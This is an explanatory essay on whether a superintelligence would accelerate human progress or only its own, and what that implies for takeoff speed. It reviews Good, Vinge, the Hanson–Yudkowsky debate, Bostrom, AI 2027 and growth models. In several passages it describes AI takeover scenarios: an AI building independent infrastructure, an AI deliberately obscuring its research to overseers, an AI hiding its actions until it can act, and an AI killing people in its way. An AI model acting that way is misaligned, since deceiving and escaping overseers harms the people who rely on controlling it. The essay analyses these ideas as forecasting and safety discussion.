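# Would a superintelligence speed up human progress or only its own, and what does that mean for takeoff speed?

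## What it means for a superintelligence to speed up progress

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Since the late 1950s, a number of scientists and writers have argued that such a system could take over designing its own successors, and that progress would then run much faster than at any time in history. The two classic statements of this argument come from the British statistician I. J. Good, in 1965, and the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in 1993. Neither settled whose progress he meant. The AI might improve very quickly while hospitals, schools and building sites carried on much as before, or its gains might spread through all of science and industry and speed up human progress too.

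### Good's argument and Vinge's version

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine, his term for a superintelligence, as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. He concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, he writes, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

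Good's definition and his remark about design are hard to dispute, but his conclusion needs more support. Suppose each generation of machine improves on its parent by half as much as the parent improved on its own. The machines would keep getting better forever, but their total gains would never exceed twice the first one. An explosion requires gains that stay large enough, or come quickly enough, to keep the process accelerating. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he doesn't show that the gains would meet this condition.

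Even if his premise is true, the argument is only about machines. Its conclusion is that a gap will open between machine and human intelligence, but that gap can widen whether human progress has stopped or is faster than ever.

Machines can pull ahead of humans without any acceleration. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives a simple model of this, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays at a fixed level X, while machine intelligence starts far below it and grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. The machine reaches the human level at time (X − a)/b and then pulls ahead at the steady rate b. People are bad at distinguishing between levels of ability below the human level, so to them this would look like a long period of no progress followed by a sudden leap, even though the growth rate never changed. "Machines leave us behind"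 and "progress accelerates" are therefore separate claims, and neither implies the other without further argument.

Good's predictions about what would happen to everyone else differed across his papers. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that once a capable enough machine had been set to design a better one, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" while human scientists perhaps played a smaller role. His 1965 monograph describes a machine that learns language from a human instructor and later teaches the instructor rapidly, which sounds more like people keeping up.

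Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, which had been estimated at £100 billion or more. He added that the machine's value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave a reason to expect rapid progress, which Good had not. He argued that greater-than-human intelligence would drive much faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He based this on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can only try things out in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at far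 higher speed would open an equally large gap between machines and humans. He called this change the Singularity, a point at which the old models of the world stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

When humans began to outpace natural selection, rabbits and chimpanzees did not speed up. They went on at their old rate while humans rearranged the world around them. Vinge comes close to making this point when he remarks that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If the analogy holds, a superintelligence would speed up its own progress rather than humanity's.

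Other passages of Vinge's essay concern human progress. Among the signs that the Singularity is near, he lists a change in human society: ideas spread ever faster, and even the most radical soon become commonplace. He also lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent by itself, large networks of computers and their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. On the last two routes, the superhuman minds are people, or started out as people. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier route, and he hoped for a while that it would also be the safer one, until he realized that it might create "a rather sinister elite". Amplification would therefore speed up progress for some people, but not necessarily for everyone.

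Vinge adds in brackets that, without superhuman minds, technology would produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He evidently saw inventing technology and absorbing it as separate tasks, and thought the second could fail. He does not say who would do the absorbing once superhuman minds arrive. If they do it themselves, for their own purposes, everyone else may still see much the same glut.

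Other writers besides Good and Vinge are imprecise about this too. Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and finds several of them mixed together in Vinge's essay. He adds that, under any of these meanings, the singularity could be local (one entity or small group takes off) or global (the whole economy does), and could happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

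### What "human progress" can mean

"Human progress" is also ambiguous. It can mean growth in what people themselves can understand and do, or improvement in the technology they use, whoever or whatever designed it. It can also mean gains in their welfare, such as longer lives, less pain, and more freedom to spend their time as they like. For most of history these have moved together, because people had to work out how to make a thing before anyone could benefit from it. With a superintelligence, people could benefit from technology that no human had worked out how to make.

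Suppose a superintelligence designs a pill that halts a common form of dementia. Trials confirm that it works, and within a few years every pharmacy stocks it. Nobody can explain how it works, because the superintelligence's explanation involves thousands of interacting proteins and the best pharmacologists can't follow it through even the first hundred. The technology in use and the welfare of many families have improved, but human understanding has not. Doctors can't say why the pill fails in one patient out of twenty, and chemists can't adapt it for those patients without going back to the superintelligence. Human ability may even have shrunk a little, if the research groups that were looking for a treatment they could understand have closed.

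A superintelligence could speed up one kind of human progress without speeding up the others. It might explain a disease clearly enough for a first-year student to follow, while the cure needs a manufacturing process that no existing plant can run. People would then understand the disease much better, but pharmacies would have no cure to offer and patients would be no better off. New technology might also arrive without improving welfare. I. J. Good expected this kind of trouble in 1962. He thought machines would have to give political and economic advice, partly to make up for problems that their own existence had caused: overpopulation, because disease had gone, and unemployment, because robots were so efficient.

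Which sense matters depends on who is asking. Someone whose mother has dementia wants the pill even if nobody can explain how it works. Understanding will matter more to someone worried about whether people can keep control of advanced AI, since it is hard to correct a system whose work nobody can follow. Economic statistics such as gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy, mostly reflect the technology in use, so they would include sales of the pill but not show whether pharmacologists understood it. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happens in a given future and still disagree about whether human progress has sped up.

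### Takeoff, transfer and diffusion

Good's argument centres on what is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does more of that research. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating. The halving example above shows that recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its speed can mean two things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Calendar speed is how many months or years takeoff lasts, and speed relative to society is how much society can adapt in that time. If AI helped courts, firms and ministries work several times faster, society might adapt much more during a two-year takeoff than it would during a five-year takeoff without that help.

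The idea behind the second measure goes back at least to 1959, when Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. Good thought it was therefore especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

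Whether society can adapt in time depends partly on what it gains from the superintelligence. Transfer happens when an AI system's speed-up passes to people and institutions outside it, as when the machine's help lets a university biology department do ten years' work in one. Good's machine that teaches its instructor would be the most direct kind of transfer, because it would add to human understanding itself. Diffusion is the spread of a technique or technology from those who have it to those who do not. The dementia pill diffuses when it goes from one country's pharmacies to every country's, which can happen while every laboratory on Earth works at its old pace. The distinction matters for AI because a method can diffuse among developers before anyone else benefits. If one company's training method leaks to its rivals, there may soon be five fast machines instead of one, even though hospitals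 and other institutions are not yet any better off.

### Three positions, and a symposium that held them all

People who accept that a machine might improve itself rapidly still disagree about whether the rest of the world would speed up too. Some think only the machine would, while people and institutions kept their old pace. Others think its advances would spread and let science, industry and government move faster. A third view is that laboratories, factories and institutions are bottlenecks, meaning steps that do not get faster and so limit the pace of everything outside the machine.

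These views could each be partly right. A superintelligence could advance quickly in software, where it depends little on people, while its medical discoveries wait for clinical trials. The disagreement is over two questions of fact: whether advances spread beyond the system that makes them, and whether AI research can accelerate without the rest of the economy accelerating too.

All three views were under discussion by 1998. That year the economist Robin Hanson organised a written symposium on Vinge's version of the singularity, because he felt that conversations about the idea wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words, and 13 responded, according to his email announcing the event, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). The invitees, whom Hanson (1998) listed with the results in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity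 Concept*, included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Good, who did not contribute. Vinge replied to each commentator, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Neither claim is about speed, although he made clear elsewhere in the replies that he expected a very fast transition and hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. Of the three senses of human progress, his claims concern only understanding, which they imply would become harder for humans.

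The commentators filled in much of what he had left open. Anders Sandberg weighed the forces that spread a technology against those that keep it in a few hands, and the philosopher Max More expected slow-moving people, organisations and physical work to hold a superintelligence back. This second objection had a forerunner. When Good published his 1962 essay, an editor added a note warning that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to get anywhere with them. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

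The view that only the machine speeds up is clearest in an exchange between Vinge and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Benford thought that any group that took off beyond the view of ordinary humanity would still depend on the rest for physical power. Vinge wrote that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and no great need of those who stayed behind.

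## The case that only the machine speeds up

Benford wrote that most of humanity would not take part in a takeoff, and Vinge objected only to his claim that those who did would still depend on everyone else. Benford argued that a "simple resistive term", meaning glitches and failures of power or support, can flatten any curve that seems to be heading for infinity. If a fraction of humanity did pass out of view, he thought the rest would barely be aware of it. But those who left would still need the public for physical power and have to protect themselves from its envy.

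Benford's claims are hard to reconcile. A group that needed electricity and protection from its neighbours would have to offer something in return, and people who were paid in superhuman medicines or machine designs would surely notice. Vinge's version is more consistent, because a group with its own power stations and factories doesn't need to trade.

The machine would speed up alone only if something kept its gains from everyone else, and five things might. Engineers can't upgrade a brain as they upgrade software, people read and decide at a fixed pace, and they may be unable to understand what the machine finds. The machine may also stop needing people, or its goals may give it no reason to share. Some of these would limit what people can understand and do, while others threaten the technology they use or their welfare.

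### Yudkowsky's local explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this view in an online debate with Robin Hanson in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He predicted a "foom", an intelligence explosion inside one project that leaves the rest of the world behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later check of both men's predictions, quotes his summary of it as "a fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

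Hanson considered what would make this believable by imagining a company, UberTool, whose tools were all useful for improving one another. It would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

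Yudkowsky attributed the difference to recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. A better word processor helps an engineer write reports, but the engineer's brain stays the same. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that throughout history people could reinvest the gains from farming, science and computers in further progress, but not in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than any in human history.

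The brain's fixed design limits human ability but not technology or welfare, and that limit lasts only until someone finds a way to improve brains too.

The AI's growth rate would depend on a number that Yudkowsky calls k, a term from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron sets off. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The first self-sustaining pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and the reaction could not keep growing without them. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, had reached a k of 1.0006 by themselves, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

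An AI's gains can be prompt or delayed. It can almost immediately rewrite its own software or buy or steal time on more servers, but better chips may need a new factory. In Yudkowsky's explosion, the prompt gains alone keep the process growing, so the AI never has to wait for the rest of the economy to speed up. He also describes two milder outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, no single AI matters much compared with billions of people, and AIs gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy.

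Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. In one of Hanson's models, computers running copies of human minds make the world economy double within months, though no mind in it is smarter than a human. Conversely, one machine might become superintelligent before the effect appeared in even one quarter's economic statistics.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know k, but he argues that it could be large, partly because later gains in intelligence during human evolution do not seem to have taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. He calls his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection also improved human brains from outside, so their history is weak evidence about what happens when a mind redesigns itself.

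### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in a more general form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into making it smarter ("optimization power"), and R is how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that the equation is true by definition. The argument therefore depends on how O and R change. Bostrom expected O to rise when an AI reached human level, because the AI would attract more interest and money. He expected O to rise faster still after "crossover", the point beyond which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work.

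Suppose outside engineers supply a constant effort W and the system adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, I. Total effort is then O = W + cI. While I is small, progress is close to steady, at W/R. Crossover comes when cI = W, and after that growth is roughly exponential if R stays constant. But if R rises in proportion to I, because each gain is harder than the last, the growing difficulty cancels out the growing effort, and progress settles at a steady rate instead of exploding, even after crossover.

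Bostrom thought R would probably fall or stay level. A project could buy more hardware, the AI could read the whole internet, and a single missing insight might complete a design that was otherwise ready. He concluded that takeoff would probably last between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

The discussion in *Superintelligence 6* raises good objections to this. Developers would probably have used the cheap hardware and the internet's text already, on the way to human-level AI. That was right about the text, since developers now train language models on roughly an internet's worth of it from the start. Bostrom also shows only that effort will increase. Crossover requires one project to contribute more to its own improvement than the whole outside world does, and projects often attract more effort without coming close to that. He gave no unit of intelligence either, so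 nobody can calculate how close a project is to crossover.

Even if crossover comes quickly, it doesn't directly determine who benefits. An example that *Superintelligence 6* uses only to explain crossover also shows this. Suppose Google makes searches 10% faster. Its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so they save 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google is far from crossover, and nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the company. Now suppose Google's tools also organise its employees' thoughts and drive their cars, so that a 10% improvement makes the staff nearly 10% more productive. Google may then have reached crossover, but people outside can use the same tools and gain just as much.

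Crossover changes how much a project needs its outside engineers, and so how much they can ask for in return. But the project could give away everything it invents or keep it all secret, whether or not its system has passed crossover.

### What people can keep up with

People who want to share in a machine's progress have to read about it, decide what to do and organise others to do it. None of that gets faster just because the machine does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By June 2027 in the story, its researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. When they suggest an experiment, the AIs often report that they tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. People need several days to double-check what the AIs do in a day. By September the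 AIs get through a year of their own time every week, so a manager who reviewed their work once a month would see it only about once every four years of the AIs' time.

This fixed pace limits what people can learn and do, and it delays new technology wherever someone has to understand or approve it first. But people can often skip those steps. Patients take medicines without reading the trials, and OpenBrain's managers defer to their AI more as its short-term advice proves good. Delegating like this can bring people new technology and better lives faster than they can read about them, though they give up some control.

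More time would not help if the results were beyond human understanding. Vinge expected progress to become harder to understand, but Hanson argued that any mind at the human level could grasp higher levels of thought in a general way, though perhaps slowly. In the 1998 symposium, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this and had come to find it more plausible. He suggested that a superhuman's conscious mind might be no deeper than a person's, but have extraordinarily good intuition to draw on. But someone could talk easily with such a mind and never learn how it reached its conclusions, just as few people can explain how they recognise a face. And if understanding comes slowly, the machine may have advanced further by the time people catch up.

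Results that nobody understands could still be useful, as the dementia pill would be. Vinge recalled suggesting that, after the Singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure might be attainable, although he granted that Michael Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable. The pill would be a measurable goal, because families could see whether it worked. The danger is greater where people have no good measure, as with a plan for a fairer tax system or an AI's account of its own motives. In *AI 2027*, an AI with its own goals exploits this by pretending that its research is too complicated for humans and giving needlessly confusing explanations.

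### Doing without people

People who can't follow the machine's work may still get a share of what it makes, as long as it needs something from them. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes a quick way it might stop needing anything from them. An AI designs proteins and emails the DNA sequences to online laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, then faster processors and other infrastructure of its own. This requires very little human help, but the AI's designs would have to work with almost no trial and error.

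The route in *AI 2027* is slower. In 2028 an AI directs human workers, through phones and augmented-reality glasses, as they build robot factories in special economic zones. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. *AI 2027* argues that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a robot economy under superintelligent management might double about once a year. It would double faster while it could still trade with the human economy. During this period the machine has a reason to pay people, and in the story they earn very high salaries.

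In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that this reason would eventually disappear. He models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and eventually do every task that growth depends on. Further growth then comes from adding computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Some people may still have jobs, but growth no longer depends on their work, and whether they share in it depends largely on who owns the computers. Vinge wrote in 1998 that if technological unemployment became permanent, arguments about economic return would have to consider "just who (or what)" was receiving it.

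Human progress, in any of its three senses, can continue even if the machine doesn't need people. But people lose their bargaining power, so what they receive depends on what they own or on the machine's goals. The two might simply separate. Vinge wondered whether superintelligences would want to live somewhere else, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He also mentioned a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth. In that outcome, which best fits the idea that only the machine speeds up, human progress might carry on at its old pace, with nobody worse off.

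Whoever controls the gains, at first the developer and later perhaps the AI, may also not want to share them. Hanson's UberTool kept its improvements to itself in order to gain more later, and OpenBrain does much the same with its best models. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect". The book's claim is limited to superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, according to *Book Review*, whose author agrees with the claim but would add "probably".

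The most serious of the five obstacles is an AI with no concern for people, which could block their understanding, technology and welfare all at once and reverse past gains. But this obstacle has little to do with speed. An AI that took fifty years to become superintelligent could be just as indifferent, and a local explosion could benefit everyone if the AI's goals were good. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2013, writing that a hard takeoff is not necessarily bad and that the outcome depends on the AI's goals. So his later forecast of disaster depends on whether current techniques can give an AI good goals, and does not follow from the explosion being local.

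### The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027* puts most of these obstacles into a single timeline. It tracks OpenBrain's speed with a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The table compares the multiplier with what the public can use.

| Date in the story | Multiplier inside OpenBrain | Best OpenBrain model the public can use |
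|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-1 (the company keeps Agent-2) |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-1 (the company keeps Agent-3) |
| June 2027 | 10 | Agent-1 (Agent-3-mini follows in July) |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-3-mini (the company keeps Agent-4) |

In June, research would slow by half without the human researchers and by nine tenths without the AIs. The two slowdowns add up to more than 100% because people and AIs make each other more productive. This makes it hard to say when OpenBrain passes Bostrom's crossover, even in a story with exact numbers.

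In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, explains why the machine might get so far ahead. He separates bottlenecks on AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks on automating the economy, such as regulations and the time needed to build factories. If both are severe, AIs spend decades improving a little, automating a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and using the results to improve again. If only the economy has severe bottlenecks, AI can improve quickly while everything else is held up.

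In the scenario, however, the wait is short. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* puts superintelligence in early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy around 2029. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, and new medicines arrive every week, though they still pass through the US drug regulator painfully slowly. By late 2029 there are cures for most diseases, poverty has ended, and most people either live on a luxurious basic income or only pretend to do their jobs. Then, in mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone because they are in its way. (The authors also wrote another ending, in which humans stay in control.)

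So the scenario is only partly a case of the machine speeding up alone. Human ability falls far behind, but technology and welfare improve enormously for about two years. The AI doesn't care about people during that time, but it shares its gains to win their trust and their permission to expand. An AI that is indifferent to people may therefore still share its advances, so sharing them doesn't prove that its goals are good.

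The authors have moved their dates several times. When they published the scenario in April 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, and that July they pushed the median back another year and a half. The forecasts then moved earlier again. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These checks mostly concern how fast AI is improving, so they are better evidence for the scenario's timing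 than for its picture of who gets left behind.

The August update also makes a very fast takeoff look less likely. Until recently the model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI with a new algorithm, so improvements took effect as soon as the AI researchers found them. Including that time makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. In Yudkowsky's terms, some gains that the model had treated as prompt are delayed.

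## The case that civilisation speeds up with it

In *AI 2027*, new medicines reach the public every week, but only after one company's AI is far ahead of everyone else. Other writers expect the rest of the world to speed up alongside the AI, or even before it. They usually use "civilisation" to mean people together with their firms, laboratories and machines, which can speed up as a whole even if not everyone in it does.

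### Farming, industry and what might come next

Robin Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's idea of a local intelligence explosion, but he also expected a singularity. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that it would be at least the third, after farming and industry. Each of those made the whole economy grow far faster, and each change took less time than the old economy needed to double.

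He calculates the doubling times from estimates of population and output. The hunter-gatherer population grew from roughly 10,000 to 4 million over about two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and output now doubles about every 15 years.

| Way of living | Doubling time | Speed-up over the one before |
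|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If the next change were about as large, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson writes that the world economy would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing the table's doubling time of 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives longer times, from about three weeks to three months. His range follows from an estimate in his earlier technical work. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) treated the Industrial Revolution as unfinished, with the economy still moving from a doubling time of 15 years to one of 6.3. Dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives between nine days and five and a half weeks.

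Few inventions could cause such a change, because most improve only a small part of the economy. Hanson (1998) had used this argument against the singularity ten years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* He pointed out that even nearly free electricity would do little at first, since consumers pay mostly for its delivery. To cause a singularity, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital, and he could not see how any single technology would do that quickly.

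By 2008 his candidate was a machine that could replace human workers. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so such a machine would affect nearly everything at once. Firms could build these machines much faster than parents can raise children, and their cost would fall with the cost of computing. The machines would only need to match people, so on this account the economy would speed up even without a superintelligence.

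The two precedents, farming and industry, suggest different fates for people who stay outside the new economy. Only a few of the 4 million hunter-gatherers took up farming, but their communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of humanity. The remaining hunters did not speed up. In Hanson's 1998 model, farming mostly replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry complemented farming, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farms with better technology.

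Hanson forecast that machines would earn most of the income from work, much as farmers once took over the land, and that wages might fall too low to live on. But people who owned land or machine businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and he thought a small part of it would be enough for humans to live comfortably.

Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the sudden steps may not be real. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single smooth curve to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks, it is roughly

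growth rate = s · y^B

Here y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling then takes about two thirds as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take only a little over three times as long as the first. The curve therefore reaches infinity in a finite time, and Roodman's median date for this is 2047.

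He doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks it might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. Curves like this have a poor record of predicting dates. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used one to predict an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead, to about 1% a year by 2020.

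The mechanism behind the curve is more useful than the date. More people have more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, and for most of history better technology fed more people. This feedback loop weakened when families stopped having more children as they got richer. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. AI could restore the loop, because an economy can turn extra output into more AI workers, much as earlier economies turned it into more people.

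Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that such a simple model can describe ten thousand years of growth. He collects radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, and suspects that researchers may know very little about ancient economies. In reply, Roodman agrees that growth may well speed up in steps, but points out that steps can also lead to explosive growth. After Hanson's next step, another might follow within days and have a doubling time of seconds.

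Both readings of the record end in an absurdity, so neither can be used to predict how fast the next economy would grow. The record does show that growth rates have changed enormously before, but even that may not carry over to ordinary research. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by equal amounts rather than equal percentages, so its growth rate falls as economies advance. This finding is a bigger problem for Roodman's curve, which depends on the old trend continuing, than for Hanson's argument, which depends on a new kind of worker.

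### Useful machines before superintelligent ones

The history of economic growth doesn't settle whether the economy would speed up before or after superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that it would speed up before. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had by then replaced Hanson as the main defender of a gradual takeoff.

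Christiano starts from the fact that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. If many people are trying to build a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly less powerful one first. He thinks that the lesser system would have almost as big an impact, so firms and governments would put it to work straight away. An AI that could do most of a drug company's chemistry, for example, would be worth a fortune years before one that could do all of it. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed, and its builders' rivals would have tools nearly as good as theirs. (Christiano turned this into a test of how quickly world output doubles.)

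One objection to Christiano's rule is that a nearly finished machine may be nearly useless. He calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Chimpanzees are also a difficult case for the rule, since their brains closely resemble human ones but they have far less than a tenth of human technology. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that 95% of a technology need not bring even 10% of its effects. He said an AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting.

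Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering. Developers do select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. A modest change to an ape's brain brought ability in many new fields at once, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

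Chatbots and coding assistants have since found many paying customers, so weak systems are clearly useful. But there could be a threshold further on, perhaps where AI can do a whole research project without human help. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Even without a threshold, the period of weaker AI could be short. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Weaker AI would come first, as Christiano says, but a court or ministry that needed five years to reorganise would finish too late.

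### A century of research in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how much faster technology would advance if AI could do every kind of research. It concludes that technology would probably advance as much in less than ten years as it did in the last hundred.

They first compare the growth of AI research effort with that of human research effort. They estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year at the time. In late 2022 a million tokens (word fragments) from one of OpenAI's models cost $20, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies of an equally good model each year. Human research effort grows by at most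 4% a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times as fast.

This growth barely raises total research effort while AI contributes little of it. Suppose all human researchers together contribute 1 unit of effort a year, and in some year AI matches them. The year before, AI contributed only 0.04, so the total was about 1.04. The total is 2 in the year AI matches human effort and 26 a year later.

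The second step is to work out how much progress the extra effort would buy. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, S is total research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, below 1, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. They set β at 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With effort growing at 4% a year, technology grows at a steady 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

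Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times that rate. To reach it immediately, effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to maintain the rate as ideas get harder to find, which is another 29-fold increase over ten years. The total increase is about 620-fold.

Their conservative scenario assumes that AI reaches parity only when developers can no longer enlarge their training runs, and that AI does not set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own software. Research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which is far more than the 600-fold increase needed for a century of progress. Returns diminish steeply, but they calculate that this growth would still produce over 300 years' worth of progress.

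This argument assumes that AI will reach parity, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades. It also assumes that copies of a model would add to research roughly as extra scientists would, and that more thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories. To account for that shortage, they treat research as 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment, based on the share of research spending that goes to labour. This raises the required increase to about 10,000 times, which is still a thousandth of the conservative estimate of the supply.

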